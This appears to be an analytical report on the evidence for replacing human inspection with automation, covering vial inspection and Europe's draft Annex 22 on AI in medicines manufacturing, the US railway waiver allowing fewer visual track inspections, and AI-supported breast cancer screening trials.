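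After the machine inspects a batch, people examine a random sample of the containers it accepted. The sample must contain no critical defects, meaning those that could harm a patient or compromise sterility. The acceptable quality limit is typically 0.65% for major defects and 4% for minor ones. If the sample fails, the manufacturer inspects the whole batch again and takes a second sample, usually with stricter limits.

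One sample can easily miss a rare defect, as in any audit of items that software has passed. Posset and colleagues suggest tracking the results across batches, which makes the samples much more useful. If 0.1% of accepted containers were cracked, people who examined 500 containers from each of 30 batches would expect to find about 15 cracked ones, or about 45 if that rate tripled.

People can check the machine more directly by reinspecting part of a batch that it has already inspected, for example 5,000 containers. This shows which defects the machine missed in normal production, including kinds that the test kit doesn't include.

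Inspecting rejected containers again is more dangerous, because each new inspection gives a defective one another chance to pass. If inspectors reject a certain defect 80% of the time, and a second inspector can return rejected containers to the batch, only 64% of containers with that defect stay out. The guide therefore advises against reinspecting rejects, except those in a "grey channel", which collects containers that the machine could not assess, for example because of bubbles or a stoppage. People can inspect these again after the bubbles have had time to disappear.

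Inspecting accepted containers again can catch defects that the first round missed by chance. But a machine that missed a certain defect will probably miss it again, so the manufacturer may need a different method.

### Europe's draft rules on AI

*Annex 22* is a draft addition to the rules for manufacturing medicines in Europe and in other countries that belong to PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on it from July to October 2025. It covers machine-learning models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

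The draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. A neural network that inspects vials can meet both conditions if its developers freeze it, as Veillon and colleagues recommend. Under the draft, models that keep learning and generative models, such as large language models, should not be used for critical tasks.

A new model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer has to measure how well its inspectors perform, as the Knapp test already requires. The draft also calls for test data that represent all the common and rare variations expected in use, with enough examples of each subgroup to give reliable results. Subgroups can include types and severities of defect, so a manufacturer could no longer test a model with only a few fibres among hundreds of glass fragments. The draft does not specify whether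 the model must match people on every subgroup or only overall. If only overall performance counts, the machine in the three-container example could still pass.

The draft also requires manufacturers to verify the labels on test data, including human verdicts used as ground truth, for example by consulting several experts or using laboratory tests. Developers must not have used the test data to build the model, and generally must not have used the same physical objects either. In Knapp's original method, engineers adjusted the machine until it matched people on the containers that people had identified as defective. With a learned model, they would need one set of vials for development and another for the final test.

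During testing, the system should record which features of an image led to each decision, for example with a heat map. This could help staff tell whether a model rejected a vial because of a particle or a bubble. A model can also label doubtful cases "undecided", like sending a container to the grey channel. Once the model is in use, the manufacturer has to watch for changes in its performance and the images it receives. If it changes the vials, for example, it must consider whether to test the model again.

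Human review can justify less testing of a model, but the manufacturer must then monitor the reviewer's training and consistency and keep records, and a person may have to check every output. This would be hard on a fast vial line, where automation is attractive because nobody has to look at most containers.

Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern of errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a model that rated the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. Its developers had trained it at a sterile-products plant, but the company also used it at a packaging site, where it never rated an incident as high risk. Reviewers approved each rating because it looked plausible, and the company noticed the problem only when it compared several months of results.

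Annex 22 was still a draft in November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to finish the annex by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

The ban on generative and adaptive models in critical uses may not last. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the announcement of a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that consultation responses suggested support for allowing such models. EMA asked experts which safeguards could make the models acceptable, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of the safeguards.

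## Railway track: automated measurement in exchange for fewer visual inspections

The largest American railroads run trains with lasers that measure the shape of the track more precisely than anyone can judge it by eye, and in return they want to send inspectors out less often. A drug manufacturer can test whether a machine finds the same particles as its inspectors, but the lasers cannot detect much of what track inspectors look for. Reducing inspections is therefore safe only if the cancelled ones would have found little that matters.

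### What inspectors look for and what trains measure

Federal rules require railroads to inspect busy main track visually twice a week. Inspectors usually drive along it in a hi-rail vehicle, a road vehicle with extra wheels for running on rails, and get out where something looks wrong. They look for cracked rails and joints, rotting ties, faulty switches, blocked drains and encroaching plants. They also look for washouts, where water has carried away the ballast (crushed stone) under the track.

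A track geometry measurement system measures the gauge (the distance between the rails), the height of one rail relative to the other, and how far each rail deviates from its proper line. Software compares the results with the limits for that class of track, which are stricter where trains run faster. This replaces some visual inspection with measurement, and nobody has to interpret an image. Trains' *BNSF rolls out locomotive-based track inspection system* describes lasers that BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, mounts on locomotives so that ordinary trains can measure the track as they run.

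Cameras can record visible damage that has not moved the rails. BNSF's camera system, THOR, photographs the rails from various angles at up to 70 miles per hour, according to Progressive Railroading's *BNSF continues to make significant strides with safety*. Murphy (2026) reports that the system covered 165,000 miles of track in 2025 and found 1,900 defects, just over one per 100 miles. Cameras automate more of an inspector's job, but the waiver the railroads won in December 2025 requires only geometry measurements.

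### A field test with independent ground truth

*Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017), from the US regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), compares visual inspection with automated geometry measurement on track in Virginia and Texas. At each site, four FRA inspectors rode over the track in a hi-rail vehicle and pressed a button wherever they saw a problem. A second vehicle measured the track geometry in four runs. Four experts from the measurement system's supplier each reviewed one run and removed apparent false alarms. An independent consultant examined the track before and after these runs to establish which places needed maintenance and which were unsafe.

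The researchers wanted to know how well each reader could tell bad track from good, regardless of how readily it raised the alarm. The usual measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-call rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The data did not fit normal curves, so the researchers used a related measure that doesn't need them. Overall, they found no difference between the inspectors and the reviewed geometry data. The inspectors were better at detecting places that needed maintenance of any kind, and the geometry system was better at detecting unsafe geometry.

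Two readers with equal scores on such a measure can find different numbers of problems. The inspectors' false-call rate was 8%, and the geometry system's was 0.7%. At those rates, if both had a d′ of 1, the inspectors would find 34% of the problems and the system 7%. In the test, both were biased towards reporting no defect and missed many problems.

At least one inspector noticed a washout, apparently caused by a separated drainage pipe, that the geometry system missed. Such damage may eventually move the rails enough for lasers to detect it, but the risk of derailment grows in the meantime.

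The conditions put both the inspectors and the measuring vehicle at some disadvantage. The researchers encouraged the inspectors to stay in their vehicle, although they would normally get out to check a suspicious spot. The measuring vehicle was too light to press on the track as hard as a railcar does, and that pressure can reveal weak ties.

### Waivers, refusals and lawsuits

Commuter railroads were the first to replace some visual inspections with geometry measurements. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), three of them received waivers, the first in 1974, that let them reduce visual inspections to once a week if they also ran a staffed geometry car every three months. Only the Long Island Rail Road still operates under such a waiver.

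Freight railroads began testing this exchange in 2018. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Approval of BNSF Railway Company Test Program To Evaluate Automated Track Inspection* (2018) describes a one-year programme on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. BNSF was to cut visual inspections from twice a week to once a week and then to twice a month, while running geometry cars at least twice a month and adding cameras. The target was to cut the rate of "unprotected red tags", BNSF's term for a category of defect, from 6.95 per 100 miles in 2014 to 4.6. The D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to the programme.

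This design added automated measurement and reduced visual inspections at the same time, so the defect rate could fall because of the added measurement even if fewer visual inspections made the track slightly worse. Other large railroads ran similar programmes, but several never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results cannot show whether doing so is safe.

In January 2021 the FRA gave BNSF a waiver for the test territory and for its 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles. BNSF soon asked to add more routes. The FRA refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee was still working on a common approach for all railroads. It refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver the same year.

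BNSF went to court, where Judge Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, wrote that the agency had barely given any reason for its refusal. The FRA refused again, this time listing things that automated systems cannot directly detect, including poor drainage, vegetation, bad ties and defective joints. In March 2024 the advisory committee closed its work on the question, after its working group had met 11 times without reaching a consensus.

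Three months later, the court in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2024) ordered the FRA to expand the waiver. It held that the agency had used the wrong legal standard and ignored its own earlier conclusions. A second judge, James Graves, agreed that the refusal was unlawful but objected that the order gave too little weight to the FRA's safety expertise. The court called BNSF's programme an apparent "unqualified success", but it was reviewing the agency's reasoning, so its rulings are weak evidence about safety.

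The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) wrote in an October 2024 proposed rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections*, that geometry systems are not a substitute for visual inspections. It changed its position in 2025 under a new administration.

### Where 4.54 and 0.01 come from

The best-known evidence for the railroads' position comes from two years of testing. Manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while automated measurement combined with fewer visual inspections found 4.54, according to *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report in The Hill.

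The figures come from BNSF's own observation, according to the 2023 court opinion, which separately cites an FRA finding that automation identified 200 defects for every one found visually. The FRA must have used a different count, because the ratio of 4.54 to 0.01 is 454, or at least about 300 after allowing for rounding.

Both of BNSF's figures almost certainly count only geometry defects. BNSF argued that the technology was better at detecting "geometry defects", and a rate of 0.01 per 100 miles is implausibly low for everything inspectors find. At that rate, an inspector who covered 50 miles every working day would find one defect in about 200 days, and inspectors would have found about three defects in the 29,000 miles of track that Union Pacific says it inspected in June 2026. Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that the company's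 inspectors identified more than 2,100 track conditions between March and early September.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that lasers find more geometry defects than people do. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that the track workers' union accepts that lasers find more. The size of the gap is less certain. Union Pacific's ratio for geometry defects is five to one, and inspectors who know that a geometry car will soon pass may have little reason to measure and record a slightly wide gauge.

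Rates per 100 miles also make more frequent inspection look less effective. Suppose 100 miles of track develop ten defects a year, and both an inspector and a geometry car find all ten. The inspector covers the track 104 times a year, or 10,400 miles, and finds about 0.1 defects per 100 miles. The car covers it monthly, or 1,200 miles a year, and finds 0.83 per 100 miles. The car appears eight times better, although both found the same defects. This could explain only a small part of a 454-fold difference, but it makes the raw rates a poor way to compare inspectors with geometry cars.

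Railroads can run as many geometry cars as they like without a waiver, as Jared Cassity of SMART-TD, another rail union, pointed out to Lassen (2025), in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*. The decision on a waiver is therefore a choice between automated measurement with the usual visual inspections and automated measurement with fewer of them. Even a perfect comparison of human inspectors and lasers would not settle it, because it depends on how many serious defects the cancelled inspections would have caught before anything else did.

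### What the union's 26% counts

The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) quotes a publication of the track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), as saying that automation can detect only 26% of all track-related defects and that only a person can detect the other 74%. On its website, however, BMWED describes the 74% as a share of the defects that human inspectors identify.

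The website's version leaves out geometry defects that inspectors miss. Suppose inspectors find 100 defects, including 26 geometry defects. If lasers find five times as many geometry defects, as at Union Pacific, they find 130. If those 130 include the 26 that inspectors found, there are 204 defects in total, and lasers can detect 64% of them. With BNSF's ratio of 454, lasers could detect more than 99%. The union and the railroads could therefore both be counting correctly and still give opposite impressions.

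Neither percentage accounts for how dangerous the defects are. Union Pacific says that 96% of the defects its inspectors found on waiver routes could safely wait for routine maintenance, but the other 4% matter more. In the union's figure, a washout or a broken rail counts the same as a minor fault. In a letter opposing the waiver, House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2025) wrote that geometry is one of 18 types of defect and that people must look for the other 17. They cited the 2021 Amtrak derailment at Joplin, Montana, which killed three passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board wrote in its report on that accident that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

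The railroads reply that lasers detect the symptoms of hidden problems. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads, their trade group, told the Associated Press that if ties or ballast fail, the track geometry will change. This argument is reasonable for damage that develops slowly, but much weaker for a cracked joint or a washout, which can become dangerous between monthly measurements. The washout in the FRA's field test had not yet produced a geometry defect that the system could detect.

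Norfolk Southern adds that inspectors with fewer routine trips can spend more time on switches and other equipment that only people can check. It credits this extra time for an improvement, during its own 18-month test, in conditions that the automated system cannot find. The company would still send inspectors out after major storms and floods. Those inspections should catch many washouts, but not one caused by a broken pipe in dry weather.

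### One visual inspection a week instead of two

The trade group asked for a national waiver in April 2025, and the FRA granted part of it on 5 December.

| | Usual rule | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections of busy main track | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | Not required on most freight track | Monthly | Monthly |
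| Deadline for acting on a severe geometry defect | Immediately | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Deadline for acting on other geometry defects | Immediately | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| If defect rates exceed the limits | No such limits | Return to full visual inspection after two months | Return the following week |

Weekly visual inspection was the most common frequency in the test programmes, and the FRA wants wider experience with it before considering less frequent inspections. The reduction to weekly visits still delays the discovery of defects that only a person can find. If visits are evenly spaced and an inspector is equally likely to notice such a defect at each one, halving the number of visits doubles the average time the defect stays in the track.

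A geometry system must cover all main track and sidings on the routes in the waiver at least once a month. A qualified employee then reviews the data and may dismiss a reading as an error, such as a false jump in gauge where two rails cross. Every other reading outside the limits counts as a defect. The railroad must protect trains from the defect, for example by lowering the speed limit, and someone must measure the track on site. The deadlines start when the employee has validated the data, and the railroad must ensure that this happens "promptly".

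As in any review limited to flagged items, the employee cannot catch a defect that the system missed. The researchers in the FRA's 2017 test suggested that such a review was not a second look at the track. Under the waiver, the weekly visual inspection provides that second look, and inspectors do not rely on the geometry system to decide where to look.

The Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the five-year waiver as a way to collect safety data. Railroads must report every month on miles tested, defects found, inspections missed and derailments, and the FRA will publish the reports with its own analysis. Railroads can choose whether to report data on earlier detection, injuries to inspectors and efficiency, although these are the areas in which they claimed benefits.

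The most unusual condition is an automatic return to human inspection when defects are too frequent. Each railroad divides its waiver routes into groups, and each group must have no more than 2.0 geometry defects, and no more than 0.1 severe ones, per 100 miles tested. A geometry defect makes the track unfit for its speed class, and a severe one requires lowering the track by at least two classes. If a group exceeds either limit, the railroad must resume the usual visual inspections on the whole group from the next inspection week until both rates are within the limits.

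### What the metrics cannot detect

The rule responds to poor track geometry but not to faults in the system that measures it. If a sensor became less sensitive, it would report fewer defects and the defect rate would fall. A system that detected nothing would pass with a rate of zero. A reviewer who wrongly dismissed real defects would also lower the rate. The FRA can catch such failures by running its own geometry cars over the same track, but it has not promised to do so regularly.

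Rotting ties, cracked joints and blocked drains do not affect either rate until they move the rails. Monthly runs can also skip crossovers, the short tracks that let trains switch between parallel lines. Success under BNSF's 2021 waiver seems to have also depended on visual inspections finding a consistent number of defects, according to the conditions that Congressman Crawford (2022) quoted in a letter to the FRA. Railroads must still report those defects under the new waiver, but an increase does not automatically restore the second weekly inspection.

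Testing more often can also lower the defect rate without improving the track. McBeth (2021), testifying for BNSF to North Dakota legislators, reported that tested miles in the state had risen from 9,380 to 23,212 while the defect rate had fallen by 81%, from 12.33 to 2.32 per 100 miles. These figures imply that the number of defects found fell by 53%, from about 1,160 to 540. Much of the improvement may have been real, but part of the drop in the rate came from dividing by more miles. BNSF plans to increase its laser measurements from 150,000 miles in 2025 to more than a million a year. The extra runs should find defects sooner, but they would also make a limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles much easier to meet.

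Averaging defect rates over a group of routes can hide a bad one. If 19 routes each have 1 defect per 100 miles and a 20th route of the same length has 20 per 100 miles, the group average is 1.95 and the railroad may keep the reduced inspections on all 20. Severe defects are harder to hide this way because their limit, 0.1 per 100 miles, allows only one in every 1,000 miles tested.

Lowering the speed limit before a test can also reduce the number of defects it finds, because slower track is held to looser standards. The FRA encourages this where a railroad knows of a problem, since it makes trains safer. It forbids a railroad to slow a whole route before a test and then restore the speed without making any repairs.

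Despite these weaknesses, the limits for geometry defects are demanding. BNSF's often-quoted rate of 4.54 would be more than twice the permitted rate if it counted the same defects. Automatic return is also useful because the railroad must restore the visual inspections without anyone first having to prove that reducing them caused the deterioration.

### The first year

Union Pacific began using the waiver in March 2026. By early September, its geometry systems had found more than 200 defects on the waiver routes, and the company reported no track-caused derailments there. Such derailments are so rare that their absence proves little. Even if the routes averaged three over a period that long, there would be a 5% chance of none. Union Pacific also says it inspects the routes more often than once a week, so its record does not fully test the reduction in visual inspections.

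CSX told the FRA that it would start on 1 July, according to a union statement in *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). The article was published by World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet that opposes the change. A CSX inspector told the site that dispatchers send the measuring trains down the same tracks every time and that two tracks in the inspector's territory are never measured. The waiver should prevent this on the routes it covers, because it requires a monthly run on all their main tracks and sidings.

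Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect around Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August. Trains derailed near the city on 11 August and 23 October, after two earlier derailments that year. But the company told the Altoona Mirror in October that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated measurement only in addition to them. If so, fewer inspections did not cause these derailments. The track may not have caused them either, since Murphy attributes just over a quarter of accidents on or near main lines to track defects.

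Five more cars derailed in Altoona on 1 December, the county's fifth derailment of the year and its twentieth since 2014, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026). The FRA will decide after the waiver's first year whether to allow even fewer visual inspections. Routes that railroads still inspect twice a week, as Norfolk Southern said it was doing around Altoona, cannot provide evidence for that decision.

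## Breast screening: trials of AI that replaces some human readings

The evidence on whether software can safely replace some human readings is stronger for breast screening than for any of the industrial cases. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, then followed them to see which cancers the screening had missed.

### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

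Screening programmes offer mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to women without symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, though several countries struggle to find enough experienced radiologists.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how breast screening works in Germany. Two radiologists read the images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had their images discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had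 cancer. About six in seven recalls were therefore false positives.

British practice varies more. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five services. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the two readings were not independent. Some services send only disagreements to a further step, called arbitration, while others send every case that either reader would recall.

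An interval cancer is one found after a negative screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The interval-cancer rate is the usual measure of what screening misses, but not every interval cancer results from a reading error. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that 8 had been clear misses, 19 had left faint signs, and 19 had left no visible sign.

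The interval cancer rate also depends on the time between screenings. Sweden invites most women every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, while Britain invites them every three years. A British programme will therefore have more interval cancers even if its readers are equally good.

### Computer-aided detection and its successors

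In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to check. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* puts its estimated cost at over $400 million a year, but a large study by Lehman and colleagues found no evidence that it significantly improved screening with digital mammography. Other researchers found that it made some radiologists less accurate and increased recalls. Because cancer is so rare, most marks are false, and radiologists, like the analysts at Braidwood, become used to dismissing them.

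Developers of the older programs specified which features of a lesion to look for, whereas current programs learn from examples. Eisemann and colleagues describe one from the German company Vara that learned from more than 2 million images. Radiologists had outlined findings in over 200,000 of them, and biopsies and later screenings helped to establish which women had cancer.

A learned model scores the whole examination, and screening programmes can use that score to decide how many people read the images. The earlier CAD software added marks to a reading that a radiologist had to do anyway, so it could not reduce the number of readings.

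### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading.

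In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the review of 46 interval cancers, which used the same kind of ten-point score, the software marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

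| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | p = 0.88 |
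| Women recalled (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% | 2.0% | |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The figures for cancers found and women recalled come from earlier analyses of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises. Among the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had a false-positive recall, so AI support found more cancers without increasing the rate of false positives.

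Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, a reduction of about 47,000. This is close to 50%, the largest reduction possible while one person still reads everything.

The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI support would miss more cancers. No trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the researchers decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher in the AI group (the non-inferiority margin). The AI group's rate was 12% lower, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had an upper limit of 1.18. This is below 1.20, so AI support narrowly met the criterion. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they do not establish that AI support reduces them. An 18% increase over the control group's rate would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

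The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 were large or advanced, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive and did not test whether chance could explain them.

Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply

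with AI support: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

with double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If AI support had found them without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. The higher sensitivity therefore shows a benefit to patients only if finding those extra cancers early helped them. Sensitivity improved across age groups and for invasive cancers, but not for in situ cancers, which have yet to spread into surrounding tissue. In extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hardest to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

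### What the software did and what the radiologists did

Transpara determined how many radiologists read each examination and placed marks on the images. Radiologists decided whom to recall, and at least one looked at every image. The 80.5% is therefore the sensitivity of radiologists and software together, and the sensitivity of the software alone could be higher or lower.

MASAI also made two changes at once, removing the second reader from most examinations and giving the remaining readers scores and marks. Removing a reader cannot by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the scores or the marks must have more than made up for the loss. The trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. A radiologist who knows that an examination scored 10 may search it harder even without a mark, because cancer is much more common among such examinations.

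*Performance across different versions* reports that the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, the other 13% would have had only one human reader. The software also gave the top score to 45.0% of interval cancers, which suggests that radiologists could have found many of them earlier if they had known where to look and believed the software. Some high-scoring cancers probably still got past the two radiologists in MASAI, since 82 interval cancers occurred in the AI group.

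### Germany: radiologists chose when to use AI

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was over four times as large as MASAI but was not randomized. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists chose whether to open the images in Vara's viewer or in their usual one. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. The research team included Vara staff.

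The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists first read these examinations without help. If a radiologist judged one to be normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

Because the alert came after the radiologist's own verdict, PRAIM separates the contributions of person and machine better than MASAI does. In the AI group:

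| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed them, though the other radiologist might have caught some. Cancer was found in 38% of these recalls, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. But radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

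After statistical correction, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The correction changes the results considerably. Without it, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of only 8%, and the recall rate was 16% higher with AI. Many radiologists had read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because their usual software had better tools for examining suspicious images. The AI group therefore had fewer cancers to begin with. Some pairs of radiologists also used AI far more than others.

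The researchers dealt with this by estimating *e*, the probability that a given pair of radiologists would use AI on an examination with a given tag. They weighted each AI-supported examination by 1 − *e* and each unsupported one by *e*. If a pair used AI for 90 of 100 examinations, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9. The weights in each group then add up to 9, so the pair influences both groups equally.

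This method removes bias from the pair or the tag, but not from anything else that affected the choice of viewer. For example, if radiologists switched away from the AI viewer after noticing something suspicious in an image, the AI group would contain fewer cancers, the method would not correct for this, and the study would understate the benefit of AI. A check with a made-up treatment that should have had no effect gave a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the interval was wide (−9.9% to 11.6%). PRAIM is good evidence that many radiologists can use AI in routine work without finding fewer cancers, but weaker evidence about how many more they find.

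The "normal" tag may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000), where no one saw the tag while reading. The numbers of cancers are small and the groups were not random, but radiologists who see a "normal" tag may search less carefully, a possibility that experiments on automation bias test directly. The median reading time in the AI group was 16 seconds for a tagged examination, 30 seconds for one without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds for one with an alert. PRAIM did not time readings in the control group, so it cannot show how much time AI saved overall.

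Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no one had read the tagged examinations. Compared with double reading, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, but the 20 cancers would have been missed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a proposal from a Norwegian simulation that radiologists read only the examinations that AI rates as high risk. This would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Both schemes would let software clear most women without a human reading, as some diabetic eye screening already does, but MASAI did not test this approach.

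### AI as the second reader

Another arrangement has one radiologist read every examination and replaces the second radiologist with software. ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study, tested this by having two radiologists and an AI program read the same women's mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI results. An examination went to a consensus conference if any of the three flagged it, so the researchers could work out what each combination would have found. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls.

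Kelly and colleagues simulated the same replacement using Google's software and past mammograms from 115,973 British women. They followed the women for 39 months and counted interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening as missed. This strict standard lowers the measured sensitivity of both software and human readers. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader.

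| | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Total work, in equivalent readings | 288,616 | 195,983 |

Human readings fell by 46%, but arbitration rose by 60% because the software's readings differed from human readings more often than human readings differed from each other. Judging by the totals, Kelly and colleagues counted one arbitration as five ordinary readings, which gives a 32% fall in work. The saving is also uneven across staff, because some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration.

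The person and the software together flagged 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had found. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the simulation replaced a reader before arbitration and a real panel might have dismissed some of the 231. Some flags were also in the wrong place. The software flagged 25% of the later interval cancers, but it marked the lesion itself in only 58% of those cases. If a woman were recalled because of a mark elsewhere in the breast, her cancer might still be missed.

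The software did best on women's first screenings. It would have recalled 7.1% of these women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and would have found slightly more cancers. Human readers rely on earlier images to tell a new change from a harmless, long-standing one, but these aren't available at a first screening.

GEMINI, a project in north-east Scotland, combined live use of another program, Mia, with simulations in 10,889 women. The University of Aberdeen and the local health service ran it with the program's maker (O'Shea, 2026, *AI mammography tool boosts detection, cuts workload*). Detection rose by 10.4%, and the researchers projected that workload would fall by more than 30%, according to Labmate Online's *AI boosts breast cancer detection by over 10%, study shows* (2026). They also estimated that women could get their results in 3 days instead of 14.

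### When the equipment changes

An AI program's scores depend on the machine that took the images. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software would have recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from an older model of mammography machine and 10.9% of those whose images came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* explains that different versions of a machine's software process images differently, which can change what an AI tool receives. In one Scottish service, upgrades to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the share of women that an AI program would have recalled, although nobody had changed the AI.

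Equipment can also lower scores, which is more dangerous. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The program's scores range from 0 to 100.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
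| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for that machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of two radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

At the shared threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers in the Philips images, while radiologists had missed 2. A separate threshold for the Philips images reduced the program's misses to 8, which is still poor. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for AI. Results in practice could be worse, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same images they used to measure performance.

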